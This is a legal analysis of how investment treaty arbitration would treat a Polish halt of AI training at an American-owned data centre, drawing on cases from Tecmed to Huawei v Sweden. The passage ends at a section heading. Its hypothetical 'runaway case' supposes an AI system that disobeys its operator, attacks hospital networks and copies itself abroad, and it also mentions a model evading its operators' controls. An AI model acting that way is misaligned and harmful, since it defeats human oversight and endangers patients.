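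The *Philip Morris* tribunal cited the *Chemtura* award with approval, but James Crawford sat on both tribunals, so their agreement carries somewhat less weight than if they had no member in common.

### A landfill permit in Mexico

The claim against Mexico concerned a hazardous waste landfill only a few kilometres from the city of Hermosillo. According to IISD's *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2011), a subsidiary of the Spanish company Tecmed bought the landfill in February 1996 for about 34 million pesos. The subsidiary had to renew its permit every year. Residents protested against the site, and in November 1998 the federal environment agency refused to renew the permit and ordered the landfill to close. The claim began in July 2000, IISD reports.

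The arbitrators first found that the owner's investment had lost all its value, because the closure was permanent and nobody could use a site full of hazardous waste for anything else. They then asked whether this burden was proportionate to the agency's aim, a test they took from the European Court of Human Rights. They added that foreign investors deserve some extra care because they cannot vote in the country whose decisions affect them.

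Mexico failed the proportionality test. The agency cited breaches of the permit, such as storing too much waste, but other officials had treated these as minor and fined the company. Mexico had no evidence that the landfill was endangering anyone's health, and the company had already agreed to move to another site. The arbitrators concluded that the agency had mainly responded to political pressure, and that the protests did not amount to a serious emergency. They ordered Mexico to pay about US$5.5 million, according to Legal Wires' *Case Study*.

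Data centres also attract local protests, usually over noise and their use of water and electricity. If Poland permanently closed one after such protests and called the closure an AI safety measure, its legal position would be much like Mexico's. A government with real evidence that a training run was dangerous would have a far stronger case.

### Effect on the owner or purpose of the measure

Some tribunals have decided expropriation claims by looking only at the effect on the owner. *Metalclad v Mexico* (2000) concerned another landfill, on land that a state governor had turned into a nature reserve. The arbitrators said they did not need to consider his motive, because the reserve permanently prevented the landfill from operating.

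The tribunal in *Methanex v United States* (2005) took the opposite approach. A Canadian company had challenged California's ban on a petrol additive that had polluted groundwater. Nedeva's *The Neglected Public Interest in Investor-State Dispute Settlement* quotes the tribunal's version of the police powers doctrine, which also requires due process and does not apply if the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate in this way.

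The choice between these approaches matters most when the owner has lost everything. If Poland permanently banned all work at the data centre, a tribunal that followed *Metalclad* would probably order compensation however well justified the ban was, while one that followed *Methanex* would probably refuse it. Under *Tecmed*, the outcome would depend on whether the danger justified such a severe measure. Later tribunals have increasingly accepted the police powers doctrine, as in *Chemtura* and *Philip Morris*, but arbitrators do not have to follow earlier awards.

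Newer treaties settle much of the disagreement in favour of the state. Under the EU–Canada agreement, arbitrators deciding whether a measure is an indirect expropriation must consider its economic impact, duration, purpose and context, and the investor's reasonable expectations. A fall in the investment's value is not enough by itself. Non-discriminatory measures to protect health, safety or the environment count as indirect expropriation only in rare cases, when their impact is so severe in light of their purpose that it appears manifestly excessive. This rule combines the police powers doctrine with a weak version of the *Tecmed* test. The agreement also limits fair and equitable treatment mostly to a list of serious breaches, such as manifest arbitrariness.

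The US–Poland treaty of 1990 has no such text. Poland could argue that the newer treaties only state existing international law, and the United States has used similar wording in its model treaty since 2004. The owner would reply that states wrote the new clauses because the old treaties protected investors more strongly. Neither argument is clearly right, so the result might depend on who the arbitrators are.

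### The tests for a halt at the Polish data centre

#### Value lost

Suppose Poland bans only the training of frontier models, the most capable ones, and lets the data centre keep its ordinary cloud customers. If training brought in €200 million of the €800 million annual cash flow, the owner would keep three quarters of its cash flow and full control of the building. An expropriation claim would almost certainly fail, as Chemtura's did. If training brought in €760 million and the owner could not find other customers, the claim would be much stronger.

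The result also depends on what counts as the whole investment. The *Chemtura* tribunal refused to set a percentage threshold. It gave the example of a state that takes one building from an investor with many other assets. The loss is total for the building but small for the investor. An AI company could therefore put its training computers into a separate Polish company with no other business. A ban on frontier training might then destroy all of the Polish company's value. Poland would answer that the arbitrators should consider everything the group owned in Poland, as the *Philip Morris* tribunal did in Uruguay.

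#### Duration

A case against Canada is probably the closest precedent for a 12-month halt. In November 1995 Canada's environment minister issued an emergency order against the export of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. S.D. Myers, an American company, had planned to ship Canadian PCB waste to its plant in Ohio. The border stayed closed to PCB exports for about 16 months. The tribunal held in 2000 that the closure was not an expropriation, because Canada had only delayed the company's opportunity.

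By this reasoning, the owner of the data centre would lose an expropriation claim over a 12-month halt, even if the site earned nothing that year. The owner might have a stronger claim if Poland kept renewing the order, since successive orders can have the same effect as a permanent one.

S.D. Myers still won its case, because the tribunal found that Canada had discriminated against the company and treated it unfairly. The owner of the data centre would likewise rely mainly on fair and equitable treatment, but would find it hard to show that a measure was arbitrary. The *Philip Morris* tribunal used the International Court of Justice's definition, under which a state acts arbitrarily if it wilfully disregards due process or does something that shocks a sense of legal propriety. A mistaken or overcautious halt would not normally meet this definition.

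#### Purpose and proportion

A government cannot satisfy the purpose test just by invoking the public interest. In *ADC v Hungary* (2006), Hungary had taken over the operation of airport terminals from foreign investors and explained that it was preparing to join the EU. Nedeva reports that the tribunal demanded a "genuine interest of the public" and found Hungary's explanation unsubstantiated. Poland should therefore record the danger it sees and the evidence for it when it issues the order. A memo written by an AI safety institute on the morning of the halt would be better evidence than an expert report that Poland commissioned for the arbitration three years later.

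The versions of the Polish order differ most in proportionality. A 12-month ban on frontier training, with cloud work still allowed, would stop only the activity that Poland considered dangerous and give it time to investigate. A permanent ban on all computing at the site would be very hard to justify unless the danger came from the site itself. A tribunal that follows *Philip Morris* would ask only whether the measure was wholly disproportionate, while one that follows *Tecmed* would weigh the burden on the investor against the measure's aim more closely. Under either approach, Poland would have a stronger case if it reviewed the halt regularly and lifted it once the danger had passed.

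#### Discrimination

Poland's position would be worst if it halted the American data centre but let a Polish rival continue the same training. Poland could then lose the protection of the police powers doctrine. It would also face a national treatment claim, which doesn't require the owner to show a near-total loss. S.D. Myers won its claim because the tribunal found that Canada's main aim was to protect Canadian waste companies from American competition. Canada had to pay about C$6 million plus interest, even though its order was temporary and dealt with a real toxin.

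Poland could have a good reason to spare a domestic company. If the Polish rival trained much smaller models, the two companies would arguably not be in like circumstances. Poland could draw this line neutrally by applying the same limit on computing power to everyone. The owner could still object if Poland had set the limit just above the rival's largest model. Documents about how officials chose the limit would then be important, and tribunals can order a state to produce them.

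#### Process

Chemtura complained that Canada had given it little information and little time to comment. The independent review board partly agreed. The arbitrators still rejected the claim because they considered the procedure as a whole, including the board's later review and the second evaluation. Only a procedural failure that was both serious and material to the outcome would have breached the treaty.

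This helps a government that has to act quickly. Poland could stop the training first, hear the owner within days and have an independent body review the order within weeks, and those later steps could make up for a hurried start. The tribunal was also less sympathetic to Chemtura because it was an experienced company that knew how the regulator worked and had missed chances to submit better data. A large AI developer that refused to give Poland its safety test results would likewise find it hard to argue later that the decision rested on poor information.

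### What an AI developer could expect

Many tribunals have become less generous to investors on legitimate expectations since ICSID's *Tecnicas Medioambientales Tecmed S.A. v. The United Mexican States* (2003). The *Tecmed* tribunal said that an investor can expect the state to act consistently, without ambiguity and with complete transparency, a standard that few governments could meet. The *Philip Morris* tribunal held that legitimate expectations depend on specific promises that the state made to attract the investment. General laws do not create an expectation that the law will stay the same, and investors should find out in advance how it is likely to change.

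A developer that invested in Poland after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 could therefore not expect to remain unregulated. The European Commission had published its proposal in April 2021, so developers that invested between those dates also had warning. But the Act also helps the investor, who could cite the exemption for research and development and the first recital, which describes the Act as preventing member states from restricting AI development unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. A developer could say that it expected rules on safety testing and sales, not a national order to stop training. Poland would reply that the Act leaves national security to the member states and that a general law is not a promise to any particular investor.

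In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Arbitrators assess an investor's expectations at the time of the investment, so these statements would have little effect on the expectations behind older investments, such as a data centre built in 2023. But for a data centre built in 2027, Poland could fairly argue that the owner had foreseen a slowdown and even asked for one.

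Uruguay made a similar argument, citing a letter in which Abal had encouraged the government to adopt effective tobacco regulation. The arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's claim about its expectations without relying on the letter. They pointed to worldwide concern about smoking.

The companies' warnings would probably matter more as evidence that the danger was real. The *Philip Morris* tribunal used the tobacco industry's internal documents to show that Uruguay's concern was reasonable. Poland could use an AI company's public warnings and safety reports in the same way. A developer that had said publicly that its technology might become uncontrollable could hardly persuade arbitrators that a government was irrational to believe it.

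The developer's best answer is that it and the other companies had called for an internationally coordinated slowdown of the whole industry, so that no one gained an advantage by continuing. A sudden order against one data centre in Poland would let competitors in other countries carry on, so the company would fall behind without the world becoming much safer. The developer could add that companies would stop warning governments about risks if arbitrators treated every warning as consent to a shutdown. This is a good argument against a halt on a single company, but it is weaker against a halt on every frontier developer in Poland, because a government can only regulate its own territory and has to start somewhere.

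The warnings would also not cancel a specific promise. If a Polish minister had written in 2025 that the owner could train frontier models at the site for ten years, and the owner had invested because of that letter, the owner would have a serious claim even under *Philip Morris* and *Methanex*. An investment fund that only owned the building and had never said anything about AI risk might also have a serious claim, because Poland could not easily hold a tenant's public statements against its landlord. Poland could still use those statements as evidence of the danger.

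## Argentina's financial crisis and the defence of necessity

If arbitrators rejected Poland's police powers defence and found that an AI halt broke the treaty, Poland could still argue that the emergency excused the breach. Argentina argued this in many of the claims that followed its economic collapse in 2001. Several American companies challenged the same emergency law under the 1991 US–Argentina treaty, but some tribunals ordered Argentina to pay more than US$100 million and others excused most of what it had done. That treaty has a security exception much like the one in the 1990 US–Poland treaty, so both sides in a Polish case would rely on these awards.

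### What Argentina did in 2001 and 2002

Argentina began to privatise state industries in 1989 and fixed the peso at one US dollar in 1991. To attract foreign buyers, it offered gas companies tariffs calculated in dollars, converted to pesos for billing, and adjusted every six months in line with American producer prices. ICSID's *CMS Gas Transmission Company and The Argentine Republic* (2005) describes these terms, although Argentina disputed their legal effect. The American company CMS began buying shares in the pipeline company TGN in 1995 and eventually owned 29.42% of it.

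By late 2001 Argentina's economy was collapsing. The central bank lost 40% of its reserves in a single quarter, unemployment was 25%, and the stock exchange had lost 60% of its value, according to Quimbee's *LG&E Energy Corporation, et al. v. Argentine Republic*, a study aid for law students. When the government limited bank withdrawals, riots and looting followed. In January 2002 an emergency law ended the peso's link to the dollar and converted the gas tariffs into pesos at the old rate of one to one. The peso soon lost about two thirds of its value, which reduced the companies' income in dollars by the same proportion.

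CMS had filed its claim in July 2001, six months before this law, because Argentina had already suspended the regular tariff adjustments. Part of its complaint was therefore about measures Argentina took before the worst of the crisis.

### The treaty exception and the general defence

Argentina relied on two defences. The first was Article XI of the treaty, under which the treaty does not preclude measures "necessary" for public order or a state's essential security interests. The second was the defence of necessity in general international law, set out in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed those articles in 2001. Courts treat Article 25 as a statement of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

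The treaty exception in Article XI is the better defence for a state. A measure that falls under it does not breach the treaty, whereas Article 25 only excuses a breach. A state must also meet all five of Article 25's conditions, including that it did not contribute to the emergency, which Article XI does not mention.

Many treaties have no such exception. The UK–Argentina treaty lacks one, and the British energy company BG Group brought a claim under it. The tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and awarded BG Group US$185 million, as IISD reports. France would also have no exception to rely on if a Chinese company sued it over a halt.

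### Why the tribunals disagreed

The *CMS* tribunal rejected both defences in May 2005 and awarded US$133.2 million. It accepted that the crisis was severe but found that it had not led to total economic and social collapse. It also found that Argentina had other options, such as adopting the dollar as its currency or directly subsidising the people and industries affected. It did not say which policy would have been best, because the existence of alternatives was enough to defeat the defence. The tribunal further found that Argentina had contributed substantially to the crisis through government policies going back to the 1980s. After applying these conditions from Article 25, it did not separately consider whether the measures were "necessary" within the meaning of Article XI.

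LG&E, an American energy company with shares in three Argentine gas distributors, got a different ruling in October 2006. Its tribunal found that Argentina had treated the company unfairly and discriminated against it, but excused Argentina from liability between 1 December 2001 and 26 April 2003, according to ICSID. The tribunal reasoned that a state can be forced to act and still have more than one way to respond, and it saw no serious evidence that Argentina had caused the crisis. Argentina had to pay for the harm outside those dates, which came to more than US$50 million according to IAReporter's *Looking Back*.

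The third approach came from a claim by Continental Casualty, an American insurer that had lost money when Argentina turned dollar deposits into pesos and restricted transfers abroad. The tribunal took the meaning of "necessary" from world trade law instead of Article 25, as IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* explains. Trade judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how restrictive the measure is, then ask whether the state had a reasonable alternative. Giorgio Sacerdoti, who presided over the tribunal, was also a judge on the World Trade Organization's appeals body at the time. Argentina lost only on a late restructuring of treasury bills. Vis-Dunbar's *Continental Casualty Company v. the Argentine Republic* (2008) reports that it had to pay US$2.8 million of the US$112 million claimed.

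| Case | Emergency defence | Sum awarded | Annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | Rejected | US$133.2 million | Partial, with no effect on the sum |
| LG&E (2006–2007) | Accepted for almost 17 months | More than US$50 million | None |
| Enron (2007) | Rejected | About US$106 million | Sum annulled in 2010 |
| Sempra (2007) | Rejected | About US$128 million | Whole award annulled in 2010 |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | Accepted for most measures | US$2.8 million | None |

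Reinisch (2006), in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, asked whether the split between *CMS* and *LG&E* was unnecessary. The facts do little to explain the split, since both companies had invested in gas under the same tariff system. The choice of arbitrators doesn't fully explain it either. Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over the *CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals, so those three rejections of the defence are less independent than they look. But Francisco Rezek sat on both the *CMS* and *LG&E* tribunals and joined both decisions, though they reached opposite results. The tribunals differed mainly in how strictly they read the conditions for necessity, particularly the "only way" condition.

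### The annulments

Argentina challenged the *CMS* award before an ICSID committee whose members included James Crawford, who had led the Commission's work on state responsibility. In September 2007 the committee found that the tribunal had made a "manifest error of law" about Article XI, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The tribunal had treated Article XI as if it imposed the same conditions as Article 25. IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2011) explains that a state can rely on the treaty exception in Article XI without meeting those conditions.

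The committee nevertheless left the US$133.2 million in damages in place, because ICSID committees cannot correct errors of law. In the committee's view, the tribunal had applied Article XI, though badly (quoted in Mondaq). The committee annulled only the finding that Argentina had failed to observe its obligations towards the investment (Giorgetti, 2007, *Introductory Note To Decision Of The Ad Hoc Committee On The Application*). CMS was still entitled to the damages because the tribunal had also found unfair treatment.

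The *Sempra* tribunal had made much the same mistake, but in June 2010 another committee treated it as a failure to apply Article XI at all. Mahla reports that the committee called this a manifest excess of powers and annulled the whole award. A month later the *Enron* committee annulled that award's damages because the tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion that Argentina had other options, without first deciding what "only way" means in law. Neither committee held that Argentina's defence was valid, and the investors were free to resubmit their claims.

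Poland is not a party to the ICSID Convention, so it would have to challenge an award in a national court. Most national courts do not review awards for errors of law, so if the arbitrators confused the two defences, as the *CMS* tribunal did, the award would probably stand.

### Three AI emergencies under Article 25

Suppose Poland halts work at the American-owned data centre in one of three situations. In the runaway case, an AI system running there has stopped obeying its operator and is attacking hospital networks. In the warning case, the laboratory that rents the centre's computers tells the government that it may lose control of its next model within months. In the precautionary case, nothing has gone wrong, but the government fears what more capable models might do and stops frontier training while laboratories abroad continue.

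#### An essential interest

The leading judgment on these conditions is the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped its share of the work in 1989, arguing that the dams would damage wetlands and threaten Budapest's drinking water. The Court readily accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, and said that an interest can be essential even if the state's existence does not depend on it.

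Poland would therefore meet this condition in all three cases if it named a concrete interest, such as the safety of its hospitals or power grid.

#### A grave and imminent peril

The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument on this point, holding that neither uncertainty about the effects of the dams, however serious, nor "mere apprehension" of a possible peril could by itself establish one. A danger far in the future can still count as imminent, but only if the state can show at the time that the danger is "certain and inevitable". Hungary had repeatedly asked for more studies, and its own Academy of Sciences had written in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction. The Court cited that report against Hungary and did not need to decide which side's scientists were right.

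The runaway case meets this test if the attack threatens serious harm. It resembles the *Torrey Canyon* disaster of 1967, when an oil tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. When other attempts to stop the pollution failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

The warning case is harder because a laboratory that says it "may" lose control is describing a possibility. The Court's demand for certainty was about distant dangers, so it would probably exclude this one if it were decades away, but it is months away. The Court also said that the word "peril" evokes the idea of risk, so Poland could argue that a well-evidenced 10% chance of a disaster is itself an established peril. The judgment doesn't address probabilities, so arbitrators could accept or reject this argument. Poland's case would be much stronger if the laboratory had handed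 over test results in which an earlier model evaded its operators' controls, while general statements about the risks of AI would add little.

The precautionary case almost certainly fails, because a government that stops training to gain time for research is doing what Hungary did. The same purpose would help Poland under the police powers doctrine, though, where a temporary halt to investigate a danger looks proportionate. Poland could plead both defences in the alternative, but the owner would quote Poland's reasons for needing more research as proof that it had not established a peril.

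#### The only way

A state cannot rely on necessity if it had another lawful way to protect its interest, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The International Court of Justice suggested that Hungary could have discharged gravel into the river below the dam to limit erosion, or treated river water to supply Budapest. It held that the higher cost of treatment did not matter.

In the runaway case, cutting the power may be the only way to stop the system if the operator cannot or will not do so. But an order that also closed three unaffected data centres would go beyond what the danger required, and the defence would not cover those extra closures. If the system had already copied itself to servers in other countries, the owner would argue that closing the Polish site no longer protected anyone. Poland could answer that the closure still removed one source of the attacks.

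A laboratory that has warned the government would probably cooperate, so Poland would have to explain why it did not accept a voluntary pause, put inspectors on site or limit the size of the training run. A strict tribunal like the one in *CMS* would probably find one of these alternatives sufficient. The *Enron* committee, however, asked whether a state must choose an alternative that is much less likely to work, and whether an alternative counts if it would also breach the treaty. Both questions help Poland. If inspectors had only a small chance of noticing a loss of control in time, it would be unreasonable to count inspection as another way of preventing it.

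In the precautionary case, development abroad makes this condition very hard to meet. If the feared system can harm Poland from anywhere, a halt in Poland alone does not prevent the danger. Cooperation with other states also counts as an alternative, so the owner would ask whether Poland had tried to negotiate a joint halt. Even if Poland showed that it had tried and the others had refused, its own halt would protect it only against systems trained in Poland.

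#### No serious harm to other states' essential interests

This condition protects the state to which the obligation is owed, here the United States, and the international community as a whole. The *CMS* tribunal found that Argentina's measures had not seriously impaired an essential American interest, although they had cost American investors a great deal. A halt that cost one data centre its profits, or set the United States back somewhat in its competition with China, would probably not seriously impair such an interest either.

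The condition could matter if Poland cut the power to the whole building while American or German hospitals relied on cloud services hosted there. Poland could reduce that risk by stopping only the dangerous system or the training run, or by giving other customers time to move. In the runaway case, Poland might be unable to give them that time, and would have to show that the attack threatened more harm than the shutdown.

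#### No contribution by the state

A state's contribution to the crisis bars the defence only if it is substantial rather than incidental. In early 1989, Hungary asked for the work to go faster, then suspended it three months later. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary could not have relied on a state of necessity even if one had existed, because Hungary had helped to bring it about "by act or omission".

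Most governments compete to attract data centres, so Poland may well have subsidised this one. But a tax break for a building that can run many kinds of software does not cause a particular system to escape control, just as a subsidy for a chemical plant does not cause a leak. On the *CMS* tribunal's approach, years of policy encouraging AI investment might still count as a substantial contribution to the emergency, which would go too far because very few European governments could then use the defence.

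The answer would change if the state had supported the dangerous work itself. If Poland had paid for the training run, exempted it from safety tests and pressed the laboratory to finish early, its conduct would closely resemble Hungary's. A government also contributes, by omission, if it receives a laboratory's warning in January and does nothing until the system attacks hospitals in October. The owner could fairly argue that an inspection in February would have avoided the shutdown. In the precautionary case, the government's earlier support matters less because the plea of necessity would already have failed for lack of an established peril.

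### How the treaty exception would change these results

Against the American owner, Poland could rely on the treaty's security exception instead of Article 25. If arbitrators read "necessary" as the *Continental Casualty* tribunal did, Poland should be able to defend the runaway case easily. It would also have a good chance in the warning case, because a threat to many lives would weigh heavily against a few months' lost income, and arbitrators would consider only alternatives that Poland could reasonably have used. Poland's subsidies would not automatically rule out the defence.

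The precautionary case would remain doubtful even on this reading. Arbitrators would ask how much a halt in one country contributed to safety, and Poland would need evidence that its halt reduced the danger. A tribunal that followed *CMS* would still apply Article 25's conditions to the exception. The 2007 committee decision is a strong argument against this, but it does not bind later arbitrators.

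### When the danger ends and who bears the loss

Under Article 27 of the Commission's articles, the excuse lasts only as long as the emergency. In *LG&E*, the tribunal held Argentina liable again from 27 April 2003 because it considered the crisis over and Argentina had not restored the tariff system or compensated the company. If engineers removed the runaway system from the Polish data centre in the second month of a 12-month halt, the remaining ten months would need a new justification.

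Article 27 also leaves open whether a state must compensate the investor for losses during the emergency. Hungary accepted that necessity would not excuse it from compensating Czechoslovakia. The *CMS* tribunal thought that compensation would be due even if the defence succeeded, because otherwise the investor would pay for protecting the state's interests. The *LG&E* tribunal held that the investor must bear its losses from the excused period.

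According to *Investment tribunals the duty of compensation in cases of necessity*, every state that has pleaded necessity in an investment case has denied that it owed such compensation. The study points out that the payment could not be reparation for a wrong, since a justified measure is lawful, so the duty to pay would need another legal basis. Article 27 does not provide one, because it only leaves open whether compensation is owed when the defence succeeds.

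The *CMS* committee said that the treaty's main promises do not apply while the treaty exception does, so no breach occurs and no compensation is due under them. An American owner in Poland would therefore probably recover nothing for the period the exception covers, but a Chinese owner in France could still ask for compensation even if France proved every condition of Article 25.

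## National security measures against technology companies in India, Sweden and the Netherlands

In 2011 India cancelled a satellite contract, partly to keep radio frequencies for its armed forces, and two groups of foreign shareholders sued under different treaties. One tribunal accepted India's security defence for 60% of the frequencies, while the other rejected it entirely. Poland would probably also cite security if it halted AI training, so why the tribunals disagreed matters. Sweden's exclusion of Huawei from its 5G networks and the Dutch intervention at the chip maker Nexperia are more similar to an AI halt in Europe, but neither has led to a publicly known award.

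### India's cancelled satellite contract

In January 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease capacity on two satellites to Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders. Devas planned to offer mobile broadband and video across India using 70 MHz of S-band radio spectrum. It paid about US$13 million in advance fees. In 2008 a subsidiary of Germany's Deutsche Telekom invested about US$75 million in Devas.

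The Indian navy had asked for its own satellite in 2004. A 2005 military planning note projected that the armed forces would need 86 MHz of the S-band by 2010 and 208 MHz by 2020. No one told Devas that this demand might threaten its contract. In mid-2010, newspaper articles suggested improper dealings behind the contract, and within five weeks India's Space Commission decided to annul it. The Cabinet Committee on Security, chaired by the prime minister, confirmed the decision in February 2011. The committee cited the needs of public utilities and society in general as well as those of the armed and paramilitary forces.

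Devas's shareholders met officials more than a dozen times in the months before the announcement without learning of the plan, according to the *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2016) in a case administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague.

#### The Devas award

Three Mauritian shareholders brought that case under the India-Mauritius treaty. The treaty does not limit a state's right to take action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests". India accepted that it could not win simply by invoking this clause, but asked the arbitrators for "a wide measure of deference".

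The arbitrators agreed to defer to India, which did not have to prove that annulling the contract was the only way to meet its military's needs. An investor who challenges a security decision has a heavy burden of proof and must show, for example, that the government acted in bad faith. But India still had to show that its security interest was "essential", which the arbitrators took to mean indispensable.

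The arbitrators thought that fear of a political scandal probably explained the hurry in June 2010. They did not reject India's defence on that ground, because governments often have several motives, and they gave the most weight to the cabinet committee's decision. India called no witness from its defence ministry and none of the senior officials most directly involved, so the arbitrators relied mainly on documents. These showed that the military had wanted the frequencies for years before the newspaper articles appeared.

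The majority accepted the defence for 60% of Devas's spectrum. It treated the loss of the other 40% as an unlawful expropriation and also found unfair treatment, as IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018) explains. The dissenting arbitrator, David Haigh, thought that India's only settled aim was to get out of the contract as cheaply as possible, and that nobody could have worked out a reasonable share for the military. He had a point, because the cabinet committee had not allocated the spectrum to any particular user and the 60% figure was the majority's own estimate.

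#### The Deutsche Telekom award

Deutsche Telekom brought its claim under the Germany-India investment treaty, which allows restrictions "to the extent necessary" to protect essential security interests. In December 2017 the tribunal rejected India's security defence and unanimously found that India had treated the company unfairly. It faulted India's reasons for annulling the contract and the lack of transparency in how India made the decision.

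This tribunal was less strict than the one in *CMS*. It read the treaty clause on its own terms, without adding the conditions of the general defence of necessity. IISD reports that India did not have to prove that it faced an emergency, had no other measure available or had not contributed to the problem. India still lost, because the arbitrators were not persuaded that its military needs required it to take back all of Devas's spectrum.

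The wording of the two treaties explains part of the difference. "Necessary" lets arbitrators compare a measure with what security required, while "directed to" mainly concerns the measure's aim. But the tribunals also disagreed about how far to trust a government with mixed motives, and Haigh rejected India's defence even under the more lenient "directed to" clause.

Deutsche Telekom won its case against India but was not paid quickly. A D.C. Circuit order in *Deutsche Telekom AG v. Republic of India* (2025) shows that the case was still before the federal appeals court in Washington in October 2025, more than 14 years after India annulled the contract.

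### How the wording of a security exception changes the review

Some treaties allow a state to take measures that "it considers necessary" for its security. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging, because the state decides what its security requires. The Devas arbitrators gave the US treaties with Uruguay (2005) and Rwanda (2008) as examples. Under such a clause, arbitrators can do little more than check whether the state acted in good faith.

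| Wording | Examples | What arbitrators review |
|---|---|---|
| "Necessary" | US–Poland, US–Argentina, Germany–India | Whether an essential interest was at stake and whether the measure went further than security required |
| "Directed to" | India–Mauritius | Whether the measure really served an essential interest |
| "It considers necessary" | US–Uruguay, US–Rwanda, CPTPP | Mainly good faith |
| No exception | China–Sweden, China–Netherlands | Security reasons only as part of other defences, such as police powers or necessity |

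Britain would therefore be in a stronger position against a Japanese investor than Poland would be against an American one. The Japanese investor would have to claim under the CPTPP, which has a self-judging exception. Poland's treaty with the United States uses the word "necessary", so *Deutsche Telekom* is a closer precedent for Poland than *Devas*.

Suppose Poland fears only frontier training, which uses a quarter of the machines at the American-owned data centre, but orders all computing there to stop. A tribunal that followed *Deutsche Telekom* might reject the security defence because the order stopped more computing than the security concern required, while one that followed *Devas* might excuse the halt for the quarter used for training and award compensation for the rest. Poland could avoid this problem by stopping only the training.

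Poland's stated reasons would matter too. Preventing a loss of control over a dangerous system should count as an essential interest, but giving Polish developers time to catch up would not. If a cabinet paper mentioned both aims, the owner could compare Poland with India.

Like the *CMS* committee, the Devas arbitrators held that a state owes no compensation for measures covered by the exception, even for permanent losses. They added that invoking security later does not excuse earlier breaches. If Polish officials had unfairly blocked the data centre's permits for a year before the halt, the owner could still claim for that year.

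### Deference to Canada's security review

The Egyptian company Global Telecom entered Canada's mobile phone market through a Canadian company when the government wanted more competition. A national security review later stopped it from converting its non-voting shares into voting ones. Global Telecom claimed US$1.8 billion, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Global Telecom Holdings S.A.E. v. Government of Canada*.

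Canada argued that the treaty excluded such reviews from arbitration. The tribunal decided that it could examine the review but dismissed the claims in March 2020. *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, describes the tribunal as having shown significant deference to Canada's security decision. Both sides then asked an ICSID committee to annul the award, without success.

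This result has limited relevance to the owner of a halted data centre. Canada denied Global Telecom additional power over a business, but the company kept its existing shares. Devas lost the contract on which its whole business depended. An AI halt is more like Devas's situation, because the owner would have to stop something it was already doing.

### Huawei's claim against Sweden

In October 2020 Sweden excluded Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, from its new 5G networks. The technology writer Femi Thomas reports that Sweden was the first EU country to impose an explicit ban. It also set a deadline of 1 January 2025 for removing equipment already installed.

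Huawei filed a claim at ICSID in January 2022 under China's 1982 treaty with Sweden. It alleges expropriation, discrimination and unfair treatment, as Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors* explains. Sweden says it imposed the ban to protect national security. Because the treaty has no security exception, Sweden has to rely on the police powers doctrine, on necessity, or on the argument that the ban was fair and that it had good reasons to treat Huawei differently.

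Sweden also raised preliminary objections and asked the tribunal to decide them first, which might have ended the case early. The tribunal refused in April 2023 because the objections were intertwined with the merits, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023). It then held a hearing from 25 November to 5 December 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). Almost two years later, no award is publicly known, and White & Case described the case in 2026 as still under way.

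The tribunal's president, Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, also presided over the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal. That is a small reason to expect close scrutiny of Sweden's explanation, although the earlier case depended on treaty wording that the Swedish treaty does not contain.

An award in Huawei's case against Sweden would show how arbitrators treat a security measure against a technology company when the treaty, like France's with China, has no security exception. However, Sweden acted against particular suppliers because of their ties to China, while a general AI halt would stop an activity whoever carried it out. Huawei's discrimination argument would not help a developer whose rivals also had to stop, so a win for Huawei would not mean that a general halt breached the treaty.

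Telecoms operators can also win compensation under domestic law. On 24 June 2026, a Danish court ordered the state to pay the network operator TDC NET 80 million kroner (about US$12 million) for removing Huawei equipment from its fibre network. TDC NET had sought 195 million kroner. The court found an expropriation under the Danish constitution because TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011 and the removal order specifically targeted that company (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*).

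Canada went further than Sweden in June 2025, when it ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to stop all operations in the country because of the risk of espionage. The order is one of the few security measures that, like a complete AI halt, stopped a technology company's existing business. Hikvision challenged it in a Canadian court and threatened a claim under Canada's treaty with China. A treaty award on the order would be a closer precedent than *Huawei*, but Hikvision is not publicly known to have started an arbitration.

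### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about US$4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law of 1952. The government feared that the company's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, would move technology and production to China. The order allowed the minister to block or reverse important company decisions. Nexperia could continue normal production, so the order was not a halt, but it is the closest known case in the EU to a government halting a foreign-owned technology company under emergency law.

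Some of Nexperia's directors had separately become worried that Zhang had a conflict of interest. They went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. In October 2025 the court suspended Zhang as a director and put almost all the voting rights in Wingtech's shares under independent administration.

Karremans suspended his order in November 2025, after about seven weeks. The court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control.

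### A threatened claim of US$8 billion

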